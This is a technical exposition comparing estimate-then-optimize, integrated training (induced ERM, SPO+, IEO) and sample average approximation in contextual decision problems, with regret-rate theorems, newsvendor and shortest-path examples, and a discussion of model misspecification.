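The ETO rate follows from the shell argument. The induced ERM rate comes from comparing a policy's regret with the random error in the data. If a policy with regret $r$ differs from the best policy at a fraction $q$ of inputs, the margin condition gives $q\le C\,r^{\alpha/(1+\alpha)}$ for some constant $C$, because few inputs are near-ties and a policy that differs often must therefore have larger regret. On the data, the two policies have different costs only on the days when they choose differently, so the random error in the difference between their average costs is of order $\sqrt{q/n}$. Induced ERM can easily choose the worse policy when $r$ is no larger than this error. Setting $r=\sqrt{q/n}$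 and substituting the bound for $q$ gives $r$ of order $n^{-(1+\alpha)/(2+\alpha)}$. The proof also requires that exact ties for the best decision almost never occur.

### A one-dimensional example

Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a problem that has one feature and one unknown parameter. The feature $x$ is uniform between −1 and 1, the decision $w$ lies between −1 and 1, and the cost is $Yw$. The expected value of $Y$ given $x$ is $f^*(x)=x$, and each observation of $Y$ has independent normal noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The best decision is 1 when $x$ is negative and −1 when $x$ is positive.

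The model class consists of the lines $f_\theta(x)=x-\theta$, which have the correct slope, so only the point where the line crosses zero is unknown. The decision switches at $x=\theta$. The true value of $\theta$ is 0, and using any other value causes regret of $\theta^2/2$.

Under ETO, least squares estimates $\theta$ by the average of $X_i-Y_i$. This average has mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2/n$, so the expected regret is

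$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2n}.$$

Induced ERM has no such simple formula when there is noise, so Hu and colleagues simulated it. They set $\sigma^2=1$ and ran 500 replications at each of several sample sizes from 32 to 2,048. On a log-log plot of regret against $n$, the fitted slopes were −1.02 for ETO and −0.669 for induced ERM. The theoretical rates give slopes of −1 and −2/3, since $\alpha=1$ here.

They attribute the difference to information that induced ERM does not use. If two neighboring inputs in the data are −0.01 and 0.02, every threshold between them leads to the same decisions on the data and so has the same average cost, which gives induced ERM no basis for choosing among them. Least squares does distinguish these thresholds, because each value of $\theta$ gives a different fit to the observed $Y_i$.

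However, the gaps between inputs are only a small part of the problem. Neighboring inputs are about $2/n$ apart. Without noise, these gaps are the only source of error, and Hu and colleagues proved that induced ERM then has regret of order $1/n^2$, or about 0.0004 with 100 observations, while ETO has none. With noise, using the midpoint of the best interval instead of its left end hardly changed their results.

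Noise makes induced ERM converge much more slowly because few observations help it choose between two nearby thresholds. Suppose there are 1,000 observations with $\sigma^2=1$, and compare the true threshold 0 with 0.1. Only about 50 inputs lie between them, and the other 950 observations have the same cost under both. The true threshold's expected cost is lower by 0.005, but the difference between the two average costs on the data has a standard deviation of about 0.014, so induced ERM can easily choose the wrong threshold. ETO uses all 1,000 values of $X_i-Y_i$ to estimate $\theta$. The estimate has a standard deviation of 0.032, so an error of 0.1 is rare. Liu describes the same effect more generally, explaining that turning predictions into decisions and costs filters out much of the information in the data.

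Statisticians knew this slow convergence from other threshold problems. Mohammadi and van de Geer (2005), in *Asymptotics in Empirical Risk Minimization*, showed that the parameters of a classifier fitted by minimizing errors converge at the rate $n^{-1/3}$ under certain differentiability conditions. Regret here is quadratic in the parameter error, so it is of order $n^{-2/3}$. *Regret Analysis in Threshold Policy Design* (2024) gives the same regret rate for a treatment threshold chosen to give the best average outcome in the data. Kitagawa and Tetenov had earlier found that the best possible rate for such rules is $n^{-1/2}$, but over a wider family of problems, including some where the treatment effect jumps at the threshold.

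### What the theorems assume and what they leave open

The fast ETO rate depends on an assumption that Hu and colleagues call recovery. There must be a constant $\kappa$ such that, for every $f$ in the class and almost every $x$,

$$\|f(x)-f^*(x)\|^2\le\kappa\,\mathbb{E}\|f(X)-f^*(X)\|^2.$$

A function with small average error then cannot have a large error at any input. The theorem needs this because $\nu$ controls only the average error of least squares, while the shell argument requires large errors to be unlikely at almost every input.

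In the one-dimensional example, $f_\theta$ differs from $f^*$ by $\theta$ everywhere, so $\kappa=1$. If the intercept were known and the slope $a$ unknown, the squared error would be $(a-1)^2x^2$. Its maximum is three times its average, so $\kappa$ would be 3 and the factor $\kappa^{1+\alpha}$ in the regret bound would be 9.

Hu and colleagues show that recovery generally holds for linear functions and for decision trees of limited depth. It fails for a class that allows arbitrarily narrow spikes, because a function can fit well on average but be far off in a small region where the best route changes. Without the recovery assumption, ETO can still achieve the same rate as plug-in classifiers if $f^*$ is smooth and is estimated by local polynomial regression.

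A slow upper bound for induced ERM could be due to a weak proof, so the comparison also needs a lower bound. Hu and colleagues showed that for any polytope, any policy class beyond the very simplest, and any algorithm that returns a policy from that class, there is a problem with margin exponent $\alpha$ on which the algorithm's regret is at least of order $n^{-(1+\alpha)/(2+\alpha)}$. The best policy for that problem belongs to the class, but $f^*$ need not belong to $\mathcal F$.

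The theorem therefore applies to ETO as much as to induced ERM. When the designer knows only that the policies are well-specified, neither method can guarantee a faster rate. The fast ETO rate depends on the stronger assumption that the predictions are well-specified too. Suppose $f^*(x)$ in the one-dimensional example is $x$ below zero and $3x$ above it. The best threshold is still 0, so the class contains the best policy, but none of its lines matches $f^*$. With unlimited data, least squares converges to $\theta=-0.5$, with a regret of 0.125, while induced ERM finds the right threshold.

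The lower bound does not rule out a faster rate for induced ERM on problems where $\mathcal F$ contains $f^*$, so Hu and colleagues overstate the result when they describe their lower bounds as rigorous proof of the gap between the two methods. The evidence for a gap on those problems is the two upper bounds, the noiseless calculation, and the simulation, which closely matches the predicted rates.

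### The shortest-path experiment

For a more realistic test, Hu and colleagues simulated routes from one corner to the opposite corner of a 5 × 5 grid with 40 edges. Each morning has five normally distributed features. The expected cost of an edge is a constant plus a weighted sum of 31 terms, which are the five features and all products of two or more distinct features. Each observed cost is the expected cost times a random factor between 0.75 and 1.25. They ran 50 replications at each sample size, from 50 to 1,000.

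Induced ERM was too hard to compute on this problem, so the experiment used SPO+, Elmachtoub and Grigas's convex substitute for the induced ERM objective. SPO+ still trains the prediction model based on the decisions its predictions lead to, but the theorems on induced ERM do not directly apply to it. Each method was run with three model classes.

| Model class | Relation to the true expected costs | Result |
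|---|---|---|
| Correct linear | Uses all 31 terms | ETO has lower regret than SPO+ |
| Wrong linear | Uses only the five features | SPO+ has lower regret than ETO, but its regret can remain high |
| Kernel | Flexible, approximates the truth without containing it | ETO's regret approaches zero, and SPO+ does worse |

The kernel result is the most useful in practice, because a designer seldom knows the right 31 terms. Although the kernel class is technically misspecified, it can approximate the true costs so well that ETO did only slightly worse with it than with the correct linear model. ETO therefore did better than integrated training with a flexible misspecified model, but worse with a rigid one.

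This is one simulated problem with smooth expected costs, and the theory guarantees little at these sample sizes. The correct linear model has 40 × 31 = 1,240 coefficients, more than the largest number of observations, so $\nu/n$ may not be small. The numerical methods also differed, because the researchers had to train SPO+ by stochastic gradient descent for the kernel model with more than 500 observations. At smaller sizes, this gave results close to those of the exact solver.

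Using SPO+ may also have put integrated training at a disadvantage when the linear model was misspecified. According to *Addressing misspecification in contextual optimization* (2024), existing methods could reliably minimize the decision cost mainly when the model class was well-specified. The paper proposes another substitute for that cost, a difference of two convex functions, with guarantees for misspecified linear models. In its experiments, the new method outperformed the existing ones under misspecification.

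Hu and colleagues still see a use for integrated training when people need to understand the model. A shallow decision tree is easy to explain but almost certainly wrong, and induced ERM at least converges to the best policy such a tree can produce, while ETO may not. If a designer can use any predictor, ETO has the further advantage of working with methods such as gradient boosting, which do not search a fixed class of functions.

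### Wrong policies, missing costs and nonlinear problems

The fast rate for induced ERM also depends on the class containing the best policy. Hu, Kallus and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Linear Optimization with Bandit Feedback*, extended the analysis to classes that do not. Let $r^*$ be the regret of the best policy in the class. For $\alpha=1$, and apart from logarithms and smaller terms, their bound has the form

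$$\text{regret}\le r^*+C_1\,n^{-2/3}+C_2\,(r^*)^{1/4}\,n^{-1/2}.$$

When $r^*=0$, the last term disappears and the fast rate returns. For any positive $r^*$, the last term eventually dominates, and the bound approaches $r^*$ only at the rate $n^{-1/2}$. When $r^*$ is small, this slowdown takes more observations to appear. For example, if the two constants were equal and $r^*$ were 0.01, the last two terms would be the same size at 1,000 observations.

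This slowdown can sometimes be avoided. *Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits* (2025) studies a related problem, in which a learner chooses an action for each new case while still collecting data. It gives the first fast regret rates relative to the best policy in a class that may be misspecified. These rates depend on a condition that generalizes the margin condition to misspecified classes.

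ETO can lose its advantage even with correct models if the data are incomplete. A driver usually records the total time of a trip but not the time on each street, which is called bandit feedback. Hu and colleagues tested this case in their 2024 paper, using a 5 × 5 grid with three features and randomly chosen past routes. With all models correctly specified, ETO had a regret of 3.34% of the best achievable cost after 400 trips and 0.35% after 1,600. The version of SPO+ that performed best at 1,600 trips had regrets of 2.30% and 0.16% at those two points. The fast rates for complete data do not explain this reversal.

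That version of SPO+ also begins with estimation. It fits a model of the street times to the trip totals, then uses the fitted times in place of the missing ones. Its success depends heavily on this model. When only the model behind the policy lacked two high-order terms, SPO+ had a regret of 0.54% after 1,600 trips, against 8.34% for ETO. When the model of the missing times lacked the same terms, the regret of SPO+ rose to 7.41%. In that case, integrated training minimizes an inaccurate estimate of the cost and loses most of its advantage.

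Nonlinear costs also make ETO harder. A problem with finitely many choices can always be made linear by treating the cost of each choice as a separate unknown, but a newsvendor who may order anything from 0 to 2,000 copies would then have to predict 2,001 expected costs for each set of features. In the 2020 paper, Hu and colleagues suggest that learning the policy directly may be more practical here. If the vendor can order any quantity on a continuous scale, no second-best order is separated from the best by a gap, so this margin condition no longer applies.

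## Smooth decision problems when the model is correct

For a newsvendor who can order any quantity, regret depends on how quickly the expected cost rises as the order moves away from the best one. If that cost is smooth and the model is correct, the regret of ETO, IEO and SAA shrinks at the same rate, $1/n$. We therefore can't rank the methods by convergence rate here, even though their rates differed for route choice.

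Standard generalization bounds can't show whether IEO or ETO performs better. Elmachtoub and colleagues (2025) derived such a bound for IEO, with an error term of order $\sqrt{q/n}$ for a model with $q$ parameters. The bound holds for all parameter values at once, so it also covers the ETO estimate. It is also loose, since the actual error is usually of order $1/n$.

In their 2023 paper, Elmachtoub and colleagues multiplied the regret by $n$ and studied the distribution of the result. They proved that for a correct model $nR$ converges to a random limit $G$ for each method, and that

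$$G^{\text{ETO}} \preceq_{\text{st}} G^{\text{IEO}} \preceq_{\text{st}} G^{\text{SAA}}.$$

The symbol $\preceq_{\text{st}}$ means "stochastically smaller than or equal to". For every threshold $t$, the limit for ETO is no more likely to exceed $t$ than the limit for IEO, and the limit for IEO is no more likely to exceed $t$ than the limit for SAA.

This result is stronger than a ranking of averages. Suppose one method always has a regret of 1, while another has 0.5 or 2 with equal probability. The first has the lower average, but it is not stochastically smaller, because its regret always exceeds 0.5 and the other's does so only half the time. If one method's regret is stochastically smaller, anyone who prefers less regret should choose that method, whatever their attitude to risk.

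The ranking reverses when the model is wrong. *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization* (2026) cites this work together with Hu and colleagues' result for linear problems, and concludes that the better method depends on both the structure of the problem and the model.

### From estimation error to regret

Let $\theta_0$ be the true parameter. Its decision $w_{\theta_0}$ is optimal, so the expected cost has zero slope there, and for nearby parameters the regret is approximately quadratic:

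$$R(w_\theta) \approx \tfrac12(\theta-\theta_0)^\top H\,(\theta-\theta_0).$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $v_0(w_\theta)$ with respect to $\theta$, taken at $\theta_0$. For the newsvendor with normal demand and a standard deviation of 1, $H$ is the single number $10\,\varphi(1.2816) = 1.755$, where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. Half of this number is the 0.88 in the earlier formula for a small miss.

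In large samples, the estimation error multiplied by $\sqrt n$ is approximately normal with mean zero and some covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Substituting this into the quadratic formula gives

$$nR \;\to\; G = \tfrac12\,N^\top H N, \qquad N \sim \mathcal N(0,\Sigma).$$

ETO and IEO have the same $H$, which depends only on the decision problem and the model class, so they differ only in $\Sigma$. Elmachtoub and colleagues proved that a smaller $\Sigma$ makes $G$ stochastically smaller. One covariance matrix is smaller than another if, under it, every weighted sum of the parameter estimates has a variance that is no larger.

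### Why maximum likelihood has the smallest error

How precisely anyone can estimate $\theta$ depends on the Fisher information,

$$I(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\!\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(z)}{\partial\theta}\right)^{2}\right],$$

which is large when a small change in $\theta$ noticeably changes how probable the data are. For a correct model, maximum likelihood has $\Sigma = I(\theta_0)^{-1}$.

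The Cramér–Rao bound relates this information to the variance of any statistic. Let $T(z)$ be a quantity calculated from an observation, with expected value $\psi(\theta)$. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}_\theta(T) \;\ge\; \frac{\psi'(\theta)^2}{I(\theta)}.$$

A statistic whose mean changes quickly with $\theta$ must have a large variance, unless each observation carries a lot of information about $\theta$. If $T$ is an unbiased estimate of $\theta$, then $\psi' = 1$ and the variance of $T$ is at least $1/I(\theta)$. With several parameters, the right-hand side becomes $\nabla\psi\, I^{-1}\,\nabla\psi^\top$.

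Because the IEO estimate may be biased, Elmachtoub and colleagues applied the bound to the slope of the cost at the best decision, $g(z) = \partial c(w,z)/\partial w$ at $w = w^*$, rather than to the estimate itself. For simplicity, suppose there is one parameter and one decision. Let $a$ be the curvature of the expected cost at $w^*$, and let $b$ be the rate at which $w_\theta$ changes with $\theta$.

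IEO looks for the $\theta$ at which the average cost on the data stops falling. Noise in the slope shifts this point, and it does so less when the cost curves sharply or the decision responds strongly to $\theta$. The large-sample variance is

$$\Sigma^{\text{IEO}} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(g)}{a^2b^2}.$$

Next, suppose $\theta$ rises from $\theta_0$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$. The best decision moves by $b\varepsilon$, and the expected cost under the new distribution has zero slope at this new decision. At the old decision $w^*$, its slope is therefore about $-ab\varepsilon$. The expected value of $g$ thus changes with $\theta$ at the rate $\psi'(\theta_0) = -ab$, and the Cramér–Rao bound gives

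$$\mathrm{Var}(g) \ge \frac{a^2b^2}{I(\theta_0)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Sigma^{\text{IEO}} \ge \frac{1}{I(\theta_0)} = \Sigma^{\text{ETO}}.$$

The general proof follows the same steps with matrices.

The two variances are equal only when $g$ is proportional to the derivative of the log-likelihood. This happens if the cost is $(w-z)^2$ and demand is normal with an unknown mean. Both $g$ and the derivative are then proportional to the difference between $z$ and the mean, and all three methods set the order quantity to the sample average.

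### The newsvendor with normal demand

Under the newsvendor's actual cost, the slope $g$ is 1 with probability 0.9 and −9 otherwise, so it has mean 0 and variance 9. It depends only on whether demand was above or below the order, while maximum likelihood also uses the size of the difference.

Suppose demand really is normal with standard deviation 1, and the vendor knows the standard deviation but not the mean. The ETO order is the sample average plus 1.28, so its variance is $1/n$. IEO coincides with SAA here, and both take the 90th percentile of the sample. With $a = 10\,\varphi(1.2816)$ and $b = 1$, the large-sample variance of their order is

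$$\frac1n\cdot\frac{9}{\bigl(10\,\varphi(1.2816)\bigr)^2} = \frac1n\cdot\frac{0.09}{\varphi(1.2816)^2} \approx \frac{2.92}{n}.$$

Multiplying each variance by 0.88 gives an expected regret of about $0.88/n$ for ETO and $2.56/n$ for IEO, which is 2.9 times as high. The IEO vendor needs about 292 days of data to do as well as the ETO vendor does with 100.

After 100 days, regret averages about 0.009 a day under ETO and 0.026 under IEO. Both are small next to the 1.75 a day that no vendor can avoid, so the choice of method matters little by then. The difference is easier to see in the probability of an order bad enough for regret to exceed 0.02 a day, which is 13% under ETO and 38% under IEO.

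The ratio of 2.9 is specific to the 90th percentile. If the two costs were equal, the best order would be the median, and IEO's expected regret would be 1.57 times ETO's. At the 99th percentile, which very few observations come near, the ratio would be 13.9.

### When IEO does better than SAA

IEO has no advantage over SAA when parameters and decisions correspond one to one, as they do with one newspaper. When there are fewer parameters than decisions, the model restricts IEO's decisions, which helps if the model is correct. SAA's error can point in any direction in decision space, but IEO's can point only in directions that a change in $\theta$ would produce. Elmachtoub and colleagues proved that this restriction never makes the limiting regret stochastically larger.

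The example of the vendor with two newspapers shows the difference. Suppose the second newspaper's mean demand really is twice the first's, and the two demands are independent, each with standard deviation 1. The table gives the expected regret in large samples.

| Method | One newspaper | Two linked newspapers |
|---|---|---|
| ETO | 0.88/n | 0.88/n |
| IEO | 2.56/n | 2.56/n |
| SAA | 2.56/n | 5.13/n |

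A second newspaper adds a second order that could be wrong. Under ETO and IEO, its sales also make the estimate of $\theta$ more precise, by just enough to keep total regret the same. SAA estimates the two percentiles separately, so its regret doubles. If the link between the newspapers is real and there is enough data, IEO's expected regret on future days is half of SAA's, even though SAA's orders had the lower cost on the data in the earlier ten-day example.

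### What the theorem requires

The expected cost must be smooth, but the cost on a single day can have kinks. The newsvendor's daily cost has one where the order equals demand, and averaging over continuous demand removes it. A choice among a few fixed routes does not qualify, because a small change in $\theta$ usually leaves the best route unchanged, which makes $H$ zero.

The Cramér–Rao bound also requires that one can exchange the order of derivatives and averages. This fails if the range of possible data depends on the parameter. Suppose demand is uniform between 0 and an unknown $\theta$. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the highest demand so far, and its error shrinks like $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$. ETO's regret then falls like $1/n^2$, which is faster than in the theorem.

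A more restrictive condition is that the parameters are identifiable from the decisions, so that any small change in $\theta$ away from $\theta_0$ raises the expected cost. The model can then have no more parameters than the decision has dimensions, which excludes some very simple models. For example, if the vendor of one newspaper knows neither the mean nor the standard deviation of demand, many pairs of values lead to the same order, and IEO cannot distinguish between those pairs.

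ETO still does better in that case, although the theorem does not cover it. The large-sample variance of its order is $1.82/n$, while that of the sample percentile is still $2.92/n$. Expected regret is therefore 1.6 times as high under IEO as under ETO, down from 2.9 times in the first calculation, where the vendor knew the standard deviation.

Overparameterized neural networks violate the condition much more severely, because many settings of their weights produce the same decisions, so the theorem does not rank the methods for such networks. Elmachtoub and colleagues also allow approximate solutions to the training problem, but the gap between the fitted and best possible values of the training objective must shrink faster than $1/n$.

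The theorem applies only in the limit of large samples and does not specify how many observations are needed for the ranking to hold. Elmachtoub and colleagues caution that a correct model may need many parameters, which makes its estimates noisy when data are limited. A smaller model that is slightly wrong can then give better decisions. They also point to work on "operational statistics", which improves on maximum likelihood in small samples by exploiting the structure of particular problems. As the sample grows, the resulting decisions typically approach those from maximum likelihood.

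This result also requires the model to be exactly correct, but Lan and colleagues showed that the same ranking holds if the model's error shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$.

### Constraints and context

The ranking of all three methods also holds when the decision has to satisfy known constraints, such as a limit on total stock. The proof is harder because a binding constraint reduces SAA's error too. For instance, if the vendor has to fill a warehouse exactly, SAA's total can't be wrong. The proof therefore has to show that IEO has a smaller error than SAA under the same constraint, not just a smaller error than unconstrained SAA.

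When the decision depends on features such as a weather forecast, Elmachtoub and colleagues compare only ETO and IEO, since unrestricted SAA just memorizes the data. They apply the Cramér–Rao bound at each value of the features and then average the results. ETO again has the stochastically smaller limit. Because the decision is now a rule that maps features to orders, the model can have more parameters than the number of quantities the vendor orders. Different parameters must still lead to different rules, so the problem with overparameterized networks remains.

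### The experiments

Elmachtoub and colleagues tested the theory on simulated newsvendor and portfolio problems. In the newsvendor tests, each unit of unmet demand cost 5 and each unsold unit cost 1, so the best order was the 83rd percentile of demand. Demand for product $j$ was normal with mean $3j$ and standard deviation 1. In the correct model, mean demand was $j\theta$, and $\theta$ was the only unknown parameter.

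With two products, they simulated 500 data sets at each sample size and counted how often $nR$ exceeded 0.5, 1 and 1.5. ETO exceeded these levels least often and SAA most often, as the theorem predicts. For this problem, the limiting probability that $nR$ exceeds 1 is 25% for ETO, 44% for IEO and 74% for SAA. The averages of $nR$, its square and its cube followed the same order, even in small samples. The theorem does not guarantee this order for the averages, because distributions can converge without their averages converging.

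The other tests compared the median and quartiles of regret.

| Problem | Set-up | Sample sizes | Simulated data sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsvendor | Five products, no limit on stock | 10 to 50 | 50 |
| Newsvendor with limited capacity | Five products, total order at most 40 | 10 to 50 | 50 |
| Newsvendor with features | One product, mean demand linear in two features, three unknown parameters | Larger than in the other tests | 50 |
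| Portfolio | Two assets with mean returns of 12 and 15, investor knows the spread but not the means | 10 to 50 | 100 |

The capacity limit was binding because the five best orders add up to almost 50. In the portfolio problem, the investor minimized 0.7 times the variance of the return minus the expected return. With correct models, ETO had the lowest regret in every test, and SAA had the highest wherever it applied.

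The newsvendor tests may even understate ETO's advantage. The formula given for the maximum-likelihood estimate divides total demand by the sum of the multipliers $j$. This estimate of $\theta$ is unbiased, but true maximum likelihood gives more weight to products with larger multipliers, whose demand is more informative about $\theta$. With five products, the simpler estimate has 22% higher variance than the true maximum-likelihood estimate.

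These results show that the ranking can appear with as few as ten observations. But the models had very few unknown parameters, and the decision maker always knew the standard deviations. The experiments therefore do not test the case that Elmachtoub and colleagues warn about, in which the model is correct but has many parameters and the data are limited.

### An earlier comparison in classification

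Decades earlier, Efron (1975) had measured the benefit of using a correct model by comparing two ways of fitting a linear boundary between two classes. Normal discriminant analysis assumes that the features in each class are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix, estimates the means and covariances, and calculates the boundary from them. Logistic regression models only the probability of each class given the features, without assuming anything about how the features are distributed.

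If the features are normal, both methods converge to the best boundary, and their excess error rates fall in proportion to $1/n$. Efron therefore compared the constants by dividing the expected excess error of discriminant analysis by that of logistic regression. He found that logistic regression was typically between one half and two thirds as effective, so it needs 1.5 to 2 times as much data for the same excess error.

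Logistic regression also fits probabilities by maximum likelihood, so it is not a form of IEO. It loses efficiency because it ignores the information about the boundary in the distribution of the features. In *Does Modeling Lead to More Accurate Classification?*, Lee and Wang extended the comparison to methods closer to IEO. A support vector machine, for example, fits the boundary by minimizing a convex substitute for the number of errors, without estimating probabilities.

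Their calculation has the same structure as the one for smooth decision problems. The expected excess error is $1/n$ times a weighted sum of the variances and covariances of the fitted coefficients, and only coefficient errors that move the boundary contribute to it. When the best possible error rate was between 4% and 10%, the support vector machine was two fifths to two thirds as effective as discriminant analysis. Boosting, which they treated as minimizing an exponential loss, was one fifth to one half as effective. The differences were smaller when the classes overlapped more.

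However, a support vector machine with the smoother squared hinge loss was more efficient than logistic regression, even though it does not model probabilities. How much efficiency a method gives up by not fitting the full model depends heavily on the loss it minimizes instead.

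## What integrated training gains when the model is wrong

ETO's advantage in smooth problems depends on a correct model. If no value of $\theta$ gives the true distribution $P$, each method still converges to some value of $\theta$ as the data grow, but the two values usually differ. Statisticians call these values pseudo-true parameters.

ETO converges to the model with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth,

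$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_P\!\left[\log\frac{p(z)}{p_\theta(z)}\right],$$

where $p$ is the true density. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Since $p$ does not depend on $\theta$, minimizing the divergence amounts to maximizing the expected log-likelihood, and maximum likelihood does the same with an average over the data. IEO minimizes the average cost on the data, so it converges to the parameter whose decision has the lowest true cost. The two pseudo-true parameters are therefore

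$$\theta^{\mathrm{KL}}=\arg\min_\theta \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_\theta),\qquad \theta^*=\arg\min_\theta v_0(w_\theta).$$

Let $\kappa^{\text{ETO}}$ and $\kappa^{\text{IEO}}$ be the regrets that remain with unlimited data. Because $\theta^{\mathrm{KL}}$ is one of the values over which IEO minimizes,

$$\kappa^{\text{IEO}}=\min_\theta v_0(w_\theta)-v_0(w^*)$$
$$\phantom{\kappa^{\text{IEO}}}\le v_0(w_{\theta^{\mathrm{KL}}})-v_0(w^*)=\kappa^{\text{ETO}}.$$

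Elmachtoub and colleagues (2023) proved that the regrets converge to these limits if each method's best solution is unique, costs and decisions vary continuously, and averages over the data converge uniformly. SAA's regret converges to zero because SAA does not use the model. SAA therefore does best and ETO worst, the reverse of the ranking for a correct model, although ties are possible.

IEO and ETO tie when the closest model in Kullback–Leibler divergence also leads to a best-in-class decision. Suppose each unsold newspaper costs the vendor as much as each one he is short, so the best order is median demand. If demand is normal, a vendor who assumes the wrong standard deviation still orders the right amount under ETO. The two methods can also tie with positive regret. If the cost is $(w-z)^2$ and the vendor fits a straight line in the weather forecast with normal errors of known variance,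 both methods reduce to least squares, so they fit the same line to any data, even if the true relationship is curved.

### A wrong model that gives the right order

Suppose the newsvendor with costs of 1 and 9 assumes that demand has a standard deviation of 1, but demand is actually normal with mean 10 and standard deviation 2. The best order is $10+2\times1.28=12.56$. With unlimited data, the two methods give these results.

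| | ETO | IEO | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean demand | 10.00 | 11.28 | 10.00 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Divergence from the truth | 0.81 | 1.63 | 0 |
| Order | 11.28 | 12.56 | 12.56 |
| Probability of a shortage | 26% | 10% | 10% |
| Regret per day | 0.93 | 0 | 0 |

A vendor using ETO knows mean demand exactly but runs short on 26% of days instead of the intended 10%. This costs 4.44 a day, compared with 3.51 for the best order. IEO overestimates mean demand by 1.28, which offsets its underestimate of the standard deviation, as in the earlier example with a standard deviation of 1.5. The IEO model therefore gives the optimal order, even though it is twice as far from the truth as the ETO model by the statistical criterion.

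That false belief is useful only for this decision. If the shortage cost drops to 1 and the vendor keeps the old $\theta$, the ETO model gives the best order, which is now 10. The IEO model gives 11.28, with a regret of 0.32 a day.

### What happens with limited data

The 2023 result has an awkward discontinuity, since the slightest error in the model can reverse the ranking. In their 2025 paper, Elmachtoub and colleagues therefore measured misspecification by degree. Their first measure is the difference between the limiting regrets,

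$$\delta=\kappa^{\text{ETO}}-\kappa^{\text{IEO}}.$$

The second, $B_0$, bounds how much certain curvatures and variances that determine sampling error differ between the truth and the fitted models. Both measures are zero for a correct model. In the example above, $\delta=0.93$ and $B_0=3$. The value of $B_0$ comes from the variance of the log-likelihood's derivative, which is 4 under the true distribution and 1 under the model.

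They then expanded the regret in powers of $1/\sqrt n$:

$$R^{\text{ETO}}\approx\kappa^{\text{ETO}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\,s^\top N+\frac1n\,G^{\text{ETO}},\qquad R^{\text{IEO}}\approx\kappa^{\text{IEO}}+\frac1n\,G^{\text{IEO}}.$$

Here $s$ is the slope of the expected cost at $\theta^{\mathrm{KL}}$, $N$ is normal noise with mean zero, and the $G$ terms are random quantities like those in the comparison for correct models. IEO has no $1/\sqrt n$ term because the expected cost has zero slope at its minimum, $\theta^*$. The slope at $\theta^{\mathrm{KL}}$ is usually not zero, so small errors in the ETO estimate change the regret roughly in proportion to their size.

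Elmachtoub and colleagues call IEO's advantage in the first two terms a "universal double benefit", but the first benefit is more important. A lower limiting regret is better for everyone, while the noise in the second term of ETO's regret averages zero, so removing it helps only a decision maker who dislikes risk.

With 100 days of data in the example, regret averages about 0.96 a day for ETO and about 0.05 for IEO. The $1/\sqrt n$ term gives ETO's regret a standard deviation of about 0.32. The last term is smaller on average for ETO, at $3.2/n$ against $5.1/n$ for IEO, but after 100 days the difference is only 0.02 a day.

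### The comparison of tail probabilities

To compare whole distributions, Elmachtoub and colleagues looked at the difference in the probability of exceeding a threshold $t$:

$$\mathcal D=P(R^{\text{ETO}}\ge t)-P(R^{\text{IEO}}\ge t).$$

A negative $\mathcal D$ means ETO has the lighter tail, so it is less likely to produce a regret that large. The table gives the main results, where $\varepsilon$ stands for error terms that vanish as $n$ grows.

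| Misspecification | $t$ between $\kappa^{\text{IEO}}$ and $\kappa^{\text{ETO}}$ | $t$ above $\kappa^{\text{ETO}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\delta$ well above zero | $\mathcal D\ge1-\varepsilon$ | $\mathcal D\ge-\varepsilon$ |
| $\delta>0$, with a smaller $1/n$ term for ETO | $\mathcal D\ge1-\varepsilon$ | $\mathcal D\le\varepsilon$, for large $t$ only |
| $\delta=0$, with $B_0$ small or zero | no such thresholds | $\mathcal D\le-C+\varepsilon$, with $C\ge0$ |

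The middle column follows from the limiting regrets. With enough data, ETO's regret almost certainly exceeds any threshold below its limit, while IEO's regret almost certainly stays below any threshold above its limit.

The second row only weakly supports ETO. Elmachtoub and colleagues conclude from it that ETO helps to prevent extremely large regrets. But for a fixed threshold and a fixed $\delta$, the advantage they derive for ETO shrinks exponentially with $n$, while the error terms shrink only polynomially, so with enough data the errors are larger than the advantage. In the newsvendor example, the row applies to regrets above about 2.5 a day. By direct calculation, with ten days of data, the probability of a regret above 3 is about 8% under ETO and 4% under IEO, so ETO has the heavier tail even in this range.

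The evidence for ETO is stronger when $\delta=0$. One can then choose thresholds proportional to $1/n$, and the advantage $C$ does not shrink as the data grow. $\delta$ can be zero even when the model is wrong. Suppose both costs are equal and demand is normal with standard deviation 2, but the vendor assumes a standard deviation of 1. The vendor then orders the sample average under ETO and the sample median under IEO. Both orders converge to the best one, but IEO's expected regret is 1.57 times ETO's, the same ratio as with a correct model.

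The condition on $B_0$ is needed because $\delta=0$ alone does not guarantee an advantage for ETO. Suppose demand instead follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal. The mean and median are still equal, so $\delta$ is zero, but the sample average has twice the variance of the sample median, and ETO's expected regret is twice IEO's.

These bounds hold for any sample size, but they may be uninformative for small samples. One error term is of order $q^{9/4}/\sqrt n$ for a model with $q$ parameters. With ten parameters, this expression falls below 1 only after about 32,000 observations, and the unknown constant in front of it could raise that number. A separate question is how small an error has to be, relative to the noise in the data, for ETO to keep its advantage.

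### The best available decision can still be bad

IEO's limiting regret is the lowest the model class allows, but it may still be high. Suppose a vendor of two newspapers assumes that mean demand is $\theta$ for the first and $2\theta$ for the second, when both means are actually 10. The vendor correctly assumes that both standard deviations are 1, and the costs are again 1 and 9.

| Method | Orders with unlimited data | Regret per day |
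|---|---|---|
| ETO | 7.28 and 13.28 | 24.2 |
| IEO | 10.52 and 19.77 | 8.7 |
| SAA | 11.28 and 11.28 | 0 |

IEO removes almost two thirds of ETO's regret, but the vendor still pays 12.2 a day when the cost could be 3.5. IEO overstocks the second newspaper because running short of the first would cost more, and under the model one order can't be adjusted without the other.

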